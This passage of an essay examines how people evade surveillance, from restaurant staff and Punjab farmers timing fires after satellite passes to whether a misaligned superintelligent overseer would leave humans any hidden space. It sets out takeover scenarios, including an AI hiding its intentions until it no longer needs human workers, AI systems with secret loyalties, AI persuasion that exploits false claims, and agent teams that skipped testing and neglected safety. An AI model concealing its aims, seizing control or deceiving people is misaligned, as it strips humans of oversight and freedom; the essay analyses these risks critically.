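Monitoring reduces pilfering in some workplaces. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to search their sales records for signs of theft, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer had paid cash. The theft that the software could detect fell by 22 per cent, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, perhaps because staff put more effort into earning tips. The researchers could not count theft that left no trace in the records.

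However, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples in 2022 and found that electronic monitoring had no effect on performance on average and slightly increased stress. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task than people who did not, and seemed to feel less responsible for their conduct. Some office workers use devices or software that move the computer's mouse to look busy. Employers can detect at least some of these tricks. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity.

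In *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025) point out that workers can generally escape monitoring by quitting, whereas prisoners cannot. They add that former prisoners often depend on temporary work through apps, which also monitor them closely. In early findings, they report that Veriato, a program companies use to monitor office staff, has also been used to monitor people on parole.

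### Burning stubble after the satellite has passed

Farmers in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana burn the stubble left after the rice harvest. The smoke adds to Delhi's severe autumn pollution, and the authorities can fine farmers for burning. Officials have counted the fires using satellites that cross the region at about the same times each day. *Timing the Flames* (Jethva, 2026) describes how the number of fires detected by these satellites dropped sharply from 2022, while other measurements from space showed the air getting hazier.

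Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, noticed puffs of smoke in late-afternoon images. According to ThePrint, he asked on social media in October 2024 whether farmers were avoiding the satellites, and added "Needs ground checking". He then examined several years of images from a South Korean satellite that stays above one point on Earth and records the region every ten minutes. NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India* reports that farmers used to light most fires between 1 and 2 p.m., when one of the older satellites was passing over, and now light most of them between 4 and 6 p.m.

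Two other groups found the same change with a European satellite. Researchers at India's space agency found that burning peaked at about 1.30 p.m. in 2020 and 5 p.m. in 2024, and that farmers were burning over fewer hours of the day. They inferred "an informed adjustment by farmers", according to Deccan Herald's *Punjab, Haryana farmers change stubble burning time window to avoid satellite detection*. The research group iFOREST found that in Punjab the share of large fires after 3 p.m. rose from 3 per cent in 2021 to more than 90 per cent in 2024 and 2025, NDTV reported. In Haryana, most large fires had occurred after 3 p.m. since 2019.

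These studies timed the fires but did not collect farmers' reasons for the change. The early date in Haryana could mean that farmers there learned about the satellites sooner or had some other reason to burn late. The evidence of intent is better in Punjab. In November 2024, a lawyer advising India's Supreme Court drew the judges' attention to a news report in which a land-records official admitted telling farmers to burn after 4 p.m. As in Udaipur, a government employee was helping people avoid government monitoring.

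The older satellites also miss fires for other reasons, such as cloud, thick smoke or the fires' small size. CEEW, an Indian research institute, used detailed commercial images to find 169 farm fires in one small area of Punjab over two days, of which the standard sensors had detected seven.

Some of the apparent decline was real, because some farmers had stopped burning their stubble. In December 2025 the Indian government told parliament that stubble burning in the two states had fallen by 90 per cent. Jethva's count for 2025 was higher than for 2024 but lower than for 2021, 2022 or 2023. A burnt field stays dark after the fire is out, so researchers can map it later, whatever time the farmer lit it. Such maps suggest that burning has fallen by 25 to 35 per cent over the years, according to Deccan Herald.

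The South Korean satellite shows that someone is burning stubble but not who. Each pixel in its images of Punjab covers about 16 square kilometres, which can contain hundreds of farms. Other satellites can pick out a single field, but they pass over less often. Even with perfect images, the state governments might not punish many farmers, who are an important group of voters. In 2024 the Supreme Court criticised both states for failing to prosecute farmers who burned stubble.

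### Which protections remained?

Surveillance mainly made it easier for rulers to observe an act and attribute it to a person, which are two of the five conditions they have to meet to punish someone.

| Setting | What surveillance made easier | What still protected people |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and petitioning in China | Recognising people and noticing their journeys | Not measured for quiet evasion |
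| Xinjiang | Observing people and identifying them | Very little, apart from hidden objects and private codes |
| Chinese factory | Observing the assembly line | Workers saw managers coming, and managers did not know the shortcuts |
| Nurses in Udaipur | Observing absences and identifying the nurse | Supervisors did not want to punish them |
| American restaurants | Spotting suspicious sales and the staff responsible | Some theft left no trace in the records |
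| Stubble burning in India | Observing fires, at first only around midday | Late fires, blurred images and farmers' votes |

Several of these protections depended on weaknesses of the observer. Workers could see managers crossing an open floor in daylight, and satellites kept to a timetable. Hidden cameras that recorded continuously would have removed both advantages, and software that could recognise a shortcut would have removed another. Better surveillance would have threatened the nurses less, because their supervisors already had the information they needed. In the inequality, the machines raised *p*, the chance of detection, but the supervisors lowered *s*, the chance of punishment, which roughly cancelled the increase.

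### The evasion nobody found

Like the colonial records, these studies cover only the evasion that somebody discovered. In the factory, in Udaipur and in Punjab, the discovery required a second observer that people had not prepared for. If two observers work independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how much both of them missed. Suppose one satellite finds *n*₁ fires, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these fires are on both lists. The total number of fires is then roughly

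*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first satellite finds 60 fires, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The satellites have found 80 different fires between them, so about 20 have escaped both. If another 100 farmers burn their stubble under thick cloud, where neither satellite can detect it, the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 200. The method undercounts when people hide from both observers in the same way, as skilled evaders would.

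The evidence may also be biased in the other direction, because people hear more about evasion that survives surveillance than about evasion that surveillance ends. Farmers who burn their fields without being caught by satellite make a better news story than farmers who stop burning, and a worker who stops stealing because of new software leaves nothing for researchers to find. In Xinjiang, where surveillance may have ended the most evasion, outsiders cannot compile even a preliminary list of cases.

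## Would a superintelligent overseer leave people any hidden space?

Even in Xinjiang, the government needed police at the checkpoints and more than a million civilians in people's homes. Any of them could get tired, take a bribe or feel sorry for someone. A superintelligent overseer might need no human help, and the people under it would then lose most of the protections that colonial subjects and collective farmers had. The case that an overseer could remove these protections is strong, but whether it would bother to depends on its goals, which nobody can know in advance.

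Nobody seems to have compared Scott's peasants directly with people living under a superintelligence. Several writers have applied his ideas to present-day technology, including Rinehart (2024) in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* lists others, including an article that compares machine learning with the way bureaucracies classify people and an essay that likens social media to plantations. Extending the comparison to a superintelligence requires combining separate literatures on surveillance, dictatorship and AI. Most of that work assumes that a human is still in charge.

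### The argument for closure

The argument that an overseer could close every hiding place has five premises:

1. It could observe nearly everything people do and say.
2. It could understand what it observed.
3. It could attribute each act to the person responsible.
4. It could respond cheaply, through machines that feel no sympathy for the people they watch.
5. It could do without human labour and support.

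If all five premises are true, people would keep only as much hidden space as the overseer chose to leave them. The premises match the five conditions a ruler has to meet to punish someone. Detection would be almost certain and punishment would take little effort, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain from nearly any evasion.

### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes what such observation might look like. He asks what governments would have to do to survive an invention that lets any individual destroy a city. In one scenario, everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag sends everything it records to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious,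 a human officer watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

If the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person a year, Bostrom writes, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. He offers the figure as an illustration, not a forecast of equipment costs, and neither recommends nor rejects the system. At the price used earlier for reading East Germany's conversations, a language model could read everything one person said for about $200 a year, which is close to Bostrom's figure but leaves out the cameras.

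Enslaved worshippers could get away from their owners by walking into the woods, but a surveillance tag worn around the neck would go wherever its wearer went. As Bostrom points out, the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what was on their screens. Since each person would wear their own tag, identifying who did what would be almost automatic.

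The second premise is harder to establish. Current models miss many coded phrases and can mistake dialect for disguise. A superintelligence would presumably understand people much better, and continuous recording would give it more context than any censor has had. It could compare how fast a man hoes the overseer's field with how fast he hoes his own. It might still be unable to tell what an ambiguous song meant or predict what the singer would do next. If its only goal were to stop dangerous acts, neither failure would matter much, because it could wait until someone took the first physical step.

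### Ruling without human helpers

Human rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace all of these people with systems loyal to a single leader. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because machines would do the strikers' jobs. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI that surpassed top human experts, provided it ran as efficiently as a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would still have to improve a great deal to match people at every task.

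Forethought's report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but an AI that seized power for itself could use the same machines. The report mentions that a misaligned AI might help with a human coup and later remove the humans.

Many earlier attempts at control failed because of the people meant to carry them out, such as the nurses' supervisors in Udaipur and the guards in Sykes's prison. A machine has no relatives in the village, and prisoners can't take it hostage. Villagers would also have trouble bribing it.

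### Secrets without leverage

The fifth premise matters even if people manage to hide things. Suppose a family under an overseer hides a sack of grain and never gets caught. In communist Hungary, missing grain affected the government because people in the towns needed it for food. An overseer whose factories and power stations ran without people would lose nothing when the sack disappeared. The family could eat the grain, but even a million families hiding grain could not win better treatment by doing so.

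Such an overseer would also have little reason to demand grain. It might mostly forbid things, such as entering certain areas, owning powerful computers or trying to build another AI. Foot-dragging doesn't work against prohibitions. A worker can resist an order to weed a field by weeding it badly, and the overseer may not be able to tell. But people can resist a ban on owning powerful computers only by owning one, which is much easier to detect.

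Bostrom argues in a footnote that a ruler who killed much of the population today would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but that AI police and robot workers could remove both dangers. They would also weaken the ruler's reasons for killing, he adds, since the ruler would be secure anyway and could keep everyone comfortable with a small share of a much larger income. This is reassuring only if the ruler cares at least slightly about people's comfort, and a misaligned AI might not.

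People might have leverage at first, because a new overseer might depend on them to run its mines, power stations and chip factories until robots could replace them. Some of these jobs require care that is hard to get by force. But a superintelligence could foresee this leverage and might hide its intentions until it no longer needed the workers.

### Outlasting the ruler

Peasants who could not defeat a ruler sometimes outlived him. In a 2005 summary of his work on totalitarianism for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. The concessions to farmers in Hungary and China came after these deaths.

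*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers whether a totalitarian government could last for thousands of years or forever. It says such governments have been brought down by foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the problem of succession. A dictator with much better AI than anyone else might overcome the first two. He could solve the succession problem by leaving power to an AI that does not die and using error-correction techniques to stop its goals from changing.

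Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and last at least another thousand, at 5 per cent (Econlib 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, partly because it gives a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself only a 5 per cent chance of success. Both admit they are guessing, and both estimates concern human rulers. 80,000 Hours is also optimistic partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist while the dictator is still trying to win. A superintelligent overseer would already have won, and it would need no successor, so people could not count on outliving it.

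### False alarms among eight billion people

An overseer that watched everybody would still have to pick out the few people it had reason to fear. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying invention whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose the overseer has a test that catches every one of these plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag

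0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter. The overseer could then give everyone it had flagged a second test, and a third. If the tests were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would clear all but one in a thousand of the remaining innocent people.

| Tests failed | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
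|---|---|---|
| One | About 8 million | 0.1 per cent |
| Two | About 8,000 | 50 per cent |
| Three | About 8 | 99.9 per cent |

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. A chemistry teacher who keeps solvents at home, or someone whose dialect sounds like code, might fail every test for the same reason. If a tenth of the first 8 million false alarms came from lasting features like these, the second test would still flag more than 800,000 innocent people, and the third would hardly reduce that number.

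Copies of one AI may well share blind spots. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that having copies of a model review each other's work did not reliably correct their neglect of safety, though the study was not about false alarms. For his own scenario, Bostrom suggests having a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch a suspicious recording and vote on whether to investigate, which would be a more independent check. An overseer might not involve people, but it could use a different kind of evidence, such as a search of the teacher's house.

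Repeated testing also lets some plotters escape if the tests are imperfect. If each test caught 90 per cent of them, only about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would fail all three, and more than 2,000 of the 8,000 would go free.

These errors would protect people only if the overseer minded making them. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An overseer that did not need anyone's work could lock up all 8 million, or watch them more closely. As in Xinjiang, false alarms would then put innocent people in more danger instead of helping plotters hide.

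False alarms would give even less cover to everyday resistance, because it is so common. If a fifth of the population were hiding something, the same test would flag 1.6 billion evaders and 6.4 million innocent people, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be evaders. Their numbers would not protect them either if machines could penalise a billion people as easily as one.

### Would it care?

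A misaligned AI would not necessarily be hostile to people or curious about them. It might watch them only for signs of danger and ignore their jokes, prayers and love affairs, much as early modern treasury officials ignored everything in a forest except the timber.

Colonial governments saved money by leaving some things unrecorded, because every census and every official cost something. An overseer with cheap sensors would save very little by doing so, and it would have to observe people at least briefly to learn which were harmless. It might therefore record everyone and examine only a small part of the recordings. People would have some privacy in practice, but only until the overseer had a reason to go back and look. If its plans changed, for example, it might examine forty years of a man's jokes that it had previously ignored.

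A superintelligent overseer would probably watch people more closely the more harm they could do to it. If a small group could build a rival AI in a basement, the overseer would have reason to watch every basement. If nothing people did could affect it, it could leave them alone, but they couldn't use that privacy to resist it.

### An overseer made of many agents

A superintelligence might run as many agents with separate jobs, and some of them might do their jobs badly. Srinivasan and colleagues gave AI systems several tasks in which safety conflicted with cost or profit. In one, the systems had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Sometimes a single agent did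 the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

The teams usually gave less weight to safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by one agent. The gap was 5 points or less for the two weakest models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The gap therefore showed no clear trend as models improved.

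Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they noticed it was missing cases. They tended to treat the problem as outside their assignment. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for about 84 per cent of the gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. An overseer's agents might behave similarly. One that monitored a farm's purchases might notice something odd and leave it to the agent that monitored the barns.

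People could not rely on this for long, since the researchers found a fairly simple remedy. They had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them. This brought the teams close to the single agent's level in most cases, though group chats were unreliable. An overseer could likewise appoint an agent to look for gaps. The study also tested only Anthropic's models, which are not superintelligent. Its agents neglected a goal shared by the whole team, but an overseer could make catching evaders each agent's own assignment.

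Disloyal agents would be harder to repair than careless ones. Forethought warns that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that would be difficult to detect, and that those systems could pass these loyalties on to the next generation they helped design. An overseer would face this danger too if it relied on systems that people had built before it took power. It would also have to ensure that new agents shared its goals, which its own makers had failed to do with it. A superintelligence might be much better at this than they were. If it was not, some of its agents might help people, as sympathetic officials have, or pursue goals of their own. People would have no obvious way to tell which agents were on their side.

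### Rival AIs

If several superintelligences shared power, people might escape from one to another, as the Sanwi escaped from the French by crossing into the Gold Coast. A rival might shelter people because its goals included some concern for them, or because they knew something useful about the overseer they had left. Foreign enemies have also destroyed some of the worst governments, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge.

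But employers took in men fleeing the Potosí draft because they wanted workers. AIs with enough robots would not compete for human labour, so most refugees would have little to offer them. Rival AIs could also agree on a border and return anyone who crossed it. And crossing a border helps only if life is better on the other side, as the Idoo knew when they had to choose between French and Liberian rule.

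A rival AI would protect people most if neither AI could defeat the other and at least one valued human freedom. A rival that only wanted to weaken the overseer might help people resist, then abandon them once it had succeeded.

### Places without sensors

Building enough sensors would take time. Caves, dense forests and remote mountains would be expensive to cover, and sensors break down. A small group that reached such a place before the overseer did might live there unobserved for years.

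Covering all the Earth's land with sensors is conceivable, though. The land area is about 149 million square kilometres, so one sensor per hectare would take about 15 billion, or fewer than two for each person alive today. One sensor could not see everything in a hectare of forest, but it might detect smoke or voices. The overseer could also move people to places it already watched, as Britain did in Kenya and Malaya, and treat anyone found elsewhere as a suspect. If everyone had to wear a tag, taking it off would attract attention, as switching off a phone did in Xinjiang.

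Roads and aircraft made the hills of Southeast Asia much less of a refuge within a few decades. Robots that could build more robots might do the same to the remaining wild places faster, although no one knows how quickly such robots could spread.

### Changing people's minds

An overseer might try to change what people think instead of searching for what they hide. If it succeeded, the hidden transcript would disappear. Timothy Mitchell raised a similar possibility in his criticism of Scott.

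AI can already persuade people more effectively than experts can in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted fourteen minutes. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by 7 pence.

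The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from giving people a lot of information quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims, which would help an overseer willing to lie.

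When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it had faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months. An overseer could repeat the conversation several times a year, though no one has tested whether repetition would keep working.

Quieter persuasion has worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues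 that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside such studies, even though any political campaign could use it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. An overseer could do that, and it could also control the schools, the news and every other AI that people talked to. The participants in these studies went back to hearing competing opinions, so the experiments are a poor guide to what a lifetime of such control would do. Many East Germans kept their own opinions through forty years of government-run schools and press, but they could watch West German television and talk to friends.

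The overseer might also find it hard to tell whether persuasion had worked. The people in these studies could give their real opinions without risk, but someone who thought the overseer would punish disagreement would have good reason to say she was convinced, and her answer would belong to the public transcript. The overseer would still need surveillance to check her answer against what she did and said elsewhere.

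A superintelligent overseer would need surveillance even more if a single person could threaten it. Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would be a weak defence against a hypothetical invention that could destroy cities. He roughly guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the remaining half could still be more than enough to cause one. Persuasion would be less useful to an overseer that feared a few determined enemies than to one that wanted a generally contented population.

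### Tolerated and secured space

A ruler tolerates hidden space when he could close it but chooses not to, as the East German government did with the private life that people led in their gardens. Hidden space is secure when the ruler cannot close it, or would lose more than he gained by trying. Soviet farm families had a more secure hold on their household plots because the state needed the families to keep working.

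Hidden space that rulers tolerate can become more secure as people get used to it. This happened with the Malaysian tithe because the ruling party cared whether farmers were angry. An overseer that needed nothing from people could end a long-standing custom as easily as a new one.

An indifferent overseer would therefore leave people tolerated space. A rival AI, an unwatched valley or a job that robots could not yet do might give them secured space, but only until the rival lost, sensors reached the valley or robots could do the job. Careless agents would leave gaps that nobody had decided to tolerate, and the overseer could close them once it noticed them.

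People would have no way to enforce tolerated space, but it might still last if the overseer's goals favoured it. Its makers might have given it some respect for human privacy even though they got its other goals wrong. The techniques that could keep a dictator's AI faithful to his wishes for thousands of years could also preserve that respect.

People would have trouble finding out whether a space was hidden from the overseer or merely tolerated by it. Suppose a Hungarian farmer thought there was an even chance that an inspector had seen his hidden pig, and inspectors confiscated nine out of ten pigs they saw. If the pig was still there a month later, the chance that an inspector had seen it would fall to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. An overseer that ignored harmless secrets would leave the pig alone either way, so the chance that it had seen the pig would stay at 50 per cent. Two friends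 could meet in a wood for years without learning whether the overseer was listening, and might find out only when they began to plan something it wanted to stop.

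## How bad would it be to have nowhere to hide?

If the overseer listened to the two friends in the wood but never acted on what they said, whether they lost anything would depend on why they wanted privacy. People have used hidden space to get enough to eat, to speak honestly with friends, to keep up a forbidden religion and to prepare for open protest. A generous overseer could give people enough food that they had no need to hide any, but it could not so easily remove their other reasons for hiding.

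### What people used hidden space for

Hidden space mattered most to people close to hunger or in danger. A Malaysian farmer who delivered less than a fifth of the tithe kept more than eight extra sacks out of every hundred he harvested. Scott thinks poaching was almost certainly the most popular crime in England between 1650 and 1850, and cottagers took peat, firewood, rushes and medicinal herbs as well as game. In Le Chambon, hiding places saved lives. An overseer that kept everyone fed and safe would remove these reasons for hiding, but if it gave people too little, or tried to kill some of them, they would have no way to help themselves.

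Plenty of food would not make up for a loss of dignity. Talking to Vinthagen, Scott compared a slave who works all day beside a foreman with a whip to a sharecropper who controls his own working day but hands over half his harvest. He guessed that people find the slave's life more degrading. Slaves also had to read their master's mood constantly, while he did not need to read theirs. Scott saw the dozens, a game in which black Americans trade insults, as practice in taking abuse without losing one's temper. People could drop that self-control for a while with friends.

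A listening machine would not necessarily spoil such company. The people who prayed in the hush harbours believed God heard every word, which presumably comforted them. They were hiding from owners who could whip them. Friends might learn to ignore a machine that never acted on what it heard, but only if they trusted that it never would.

Secrecy has helped people keep a banned religion, but cultures can also survive in full view. Scott's example is the Bavarians who insisted on keeping crosses in their schools until Hitler gave way. An overseer with no interest in religion might leave worshippers alone, and then they would not need to meet at night.

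Preparing for open change depends more on secrecy. According to Scott, whether a worker joins a strike depends largely on his relations with the people at the next machine, with whom he drinks and complains about the bosses. These friendships form long before anyone plans a strike. This is why Scott objected to Michel Foucault's work, which described how modern institutions train people to police themselves. Foucault's best-known example was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building whose occupants never know whether someone is watching them. Scott said he could not have written *Seeing Like a State* without Foucault, but complained that Foucault had promised a study of resistance and never produced one.

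Scott also complained that Foucault's account of power left people "no place to stand to resist". That could be literally true under an overseer that watched everyone. People might still hate the overseer, but they could not safely find out who agreed with them. They would lose most from this while the overseer still depended on human workers or had a rival. If it needed nothing from them, a strike would fail even if they could organize one.

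### The right to opacity

The poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant came from Martinique, a Caribbean island that France colonised in the seventeenth century. He demanded a "right to opacity" in a 1981 book and kept demanding it for the rest of his life, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Édouard Glissant* (2023). His main statement of this right is *For Opacity*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Poetics of Relation*.

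Glissant objects that, in Western thought, understanding someone means measuring him against a scale and so reducing him to what the scale can show. Tolerance does not solve the problem, because a person who accepts my difference may still be judging how far I am from his own norm. Glissant connects this kind of understanding with the French verb *comprendre*, "to understand", which contains *prendre*, "to take". He thinks people can work together and like one another without grasping each other in this way. He also accepts that parts of his own identity are obscure to him.

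When Glissant first made this demand, people protested that nobody can communicate with what they do not understand. He replied that opacity does not mean shutting oneself away. Opacity therefore differs from secrecy. A villager with nothing to hide could still object to a census that reduced her to a category.

A superintelligence that could follow every person's life in full detail might not need to sort people into categories, so it might avoid the crude simplifications that Glissant associated with colonial rule. But Glissant also thought it impossible to reduce anyone to a truth "he would not have generated on his own". On that view, even a very accurate account of who people are would wrong them if the overseer treated it as definitive.

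A right also needs someone to uphold it. *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* (2019) argues that opacity is a political achievement, not a protection that a people has automatically. People with no way to pressure an overseer could not achieve it, though the overseer might grant them something like it as a favour.

### Kind masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit would not call people free if they depended on such favours. In his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave whose master never whips him is still unfree, because the master could start at any time.

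Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that pets are still pets even if their owners are kind, and that even an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would dominate them unless they could stop it when they disagreed. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could presumably stop people from overthrowing it. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI.

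Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have reason to flatter it, and would struggle to plan while worrying about how it would react.

Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so by his definition people would be a little freer in a place the overseer could not reach. A place it merely tolerated might make their lives more pleasant, but would not make them freer, because the overseer could enter whenever it liked.

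Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that an all-powerful God would dominate people in the same way, however good he was, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks most people who like the idea of God would reject that conclusion. He suggests that they should want "optimal" freedom instead of complete freedom. In his example, a corrupted future humanity sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI with the power to stop this would dominate humanity, but Luck thinks the future with that AI is clearly better.

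The comparison with an all-powerful God will not persuade someone who also dislikes the idea of such a God. It also works only if the dominating power interferes for the right reasons, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would. The overseer is misaligned by definition, so Luck's defence would apply to it only if its mistaken goals happened to include restraint towards people.

### What being watched does to people

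Researchers have studied how people behave when they think someone is watching. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, with more than 81 million page views in all. It was legal to read the articles related to terrorism, but views of them fell by 20 per cent immediately and stayed lower, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney calls the evidence clear and compelling. However, the news reached everyone at about the same time, so he could not compare people who had heard it with similar people who had not.

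In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks, each with a notification and a news story on a sensitive subject. Each time, participants were randomly assigned a version, with a 70 per cent chance of getting one that mentioned data collection. For example, one story was about abortion bans in US states, and the version that mentioned data collection was about women who deleted period-tracking apps because of such bans. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online.

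The surveillance stories lowered that comfort by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They also reduced the odds that people felt comfortable searching for information by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would answer a personal question by 23 per cent. These effects are small, but a story about somebody else's data is much milder than a camera in the bedroom. People who happened to receive more surveillance stories over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable overall.

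Fear of the government seems to have a similar effect in an autocracy. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the authorities had killed hundreds during protests in January 2022. Some participants first read that the government might be able to see what they did online, which made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not, perhaps because the first group knew better which questions were dangerous. Other participants were told that encryption would protect their answers, but this made no detectable difference. An overseer that promised never to punish anyone might also have trouble reassuring people.

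People may also react differently to being watched by a machine than by a person. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked students to invent ideas for a theme park during a video call. A research assistant or a supposed AI watched them and told them after three minutes that they needed more ideas. The students who thought an AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and did worse on the next task. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt they had less autonomy under AI monitoring than under human monitoring and were more inclined to resist it. Both effects were weaker when the monitoring was meant to help them improve.

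Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found almost the opposite. In five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. The two sets of results are compatible if people mind being watched by a machine mainly when it has consequences. A 2026 review, *The algorithmic management paradox*, similarly concludes that monitoring at work does most harm when employees feel it is used to control them. A machine that only observed people might therefore bother them less than a nosy neighbour would, but one that also graded and corrected them could be worse than a human boss.

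Being watched can affect people even when they do not feel distressed. In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) showed 54 students faces that a flickering pattern hid from awareness. Students who knew that cameras were on them noticed the faces after about 3.0 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the others. Their reported anxiety did not change, and most said the feeling of being watched was mild. In a separate test with abstract patterns, the cameras made no difference. The study was small, and noticing faces sooner is not itself a harm, but the result suggests that being watched can make people more alert to others without their realising it.

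None of these experiments lasted longer than six weeks or left people with nowhere private to go. The Stasi's informers seem to have damaged trust for decades, but they were friends and colleagues, and a machine might not turn people against each other in the same way. Workers on the curtained lines in the Chinese factory used their privacy to try out better methods, which suggests that people who never had any privacy might experiment less.

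### The case for being seen

Some people have good reason to want a ruler to see more. Peacock and colleagues describe a digital necklace that health workers in rural India tried out for storing babies' vaccination records, and pillboxes that recorded whether tuberculosis and HIV patients took their medicine. Some patients grew fond of the boxes, and one called hers "my child". When Egypt ruled Gaza between 1948 and 1967, its police watched the population closely, which helped officials learn about grievances. After hearing complaints about a shortage of cash, officials told banks to issue more. Some residents also felt safer.

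The same systems could be used against the people they helped. The police in Gaza also enforced rules about contact between men and women and discouraged people from joining dissident groups. In Arizona in the 1950s, doctors brought the Navajo an effective drug for tuberculosis, then secretly tested whether patients were taking it. Many patients were afraid to take part because a urine test might have revealed their religious use of peyote, a cactus the tribal council had banned.

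Hidden spaces can also be dangerous for the weaker people inside them. Scott told Vinthagen that the average man can physically overpower the average woman, and that many women learn to placate men for this reason. A home that officials cannot see into may protect a family from the state but also leave a wife alone with a violent husband. She might welcome an overseer that stopped him. Luck suggests that a powerful AI should intervene when a parent burns a child with a cigarette, but not when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly.

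Surveillance may improve ordinary behaviour too. Seymour and colleagues cite many studies in which people who thought someone was watching gave more to others and were less likely to steal, cheat or drop litter.

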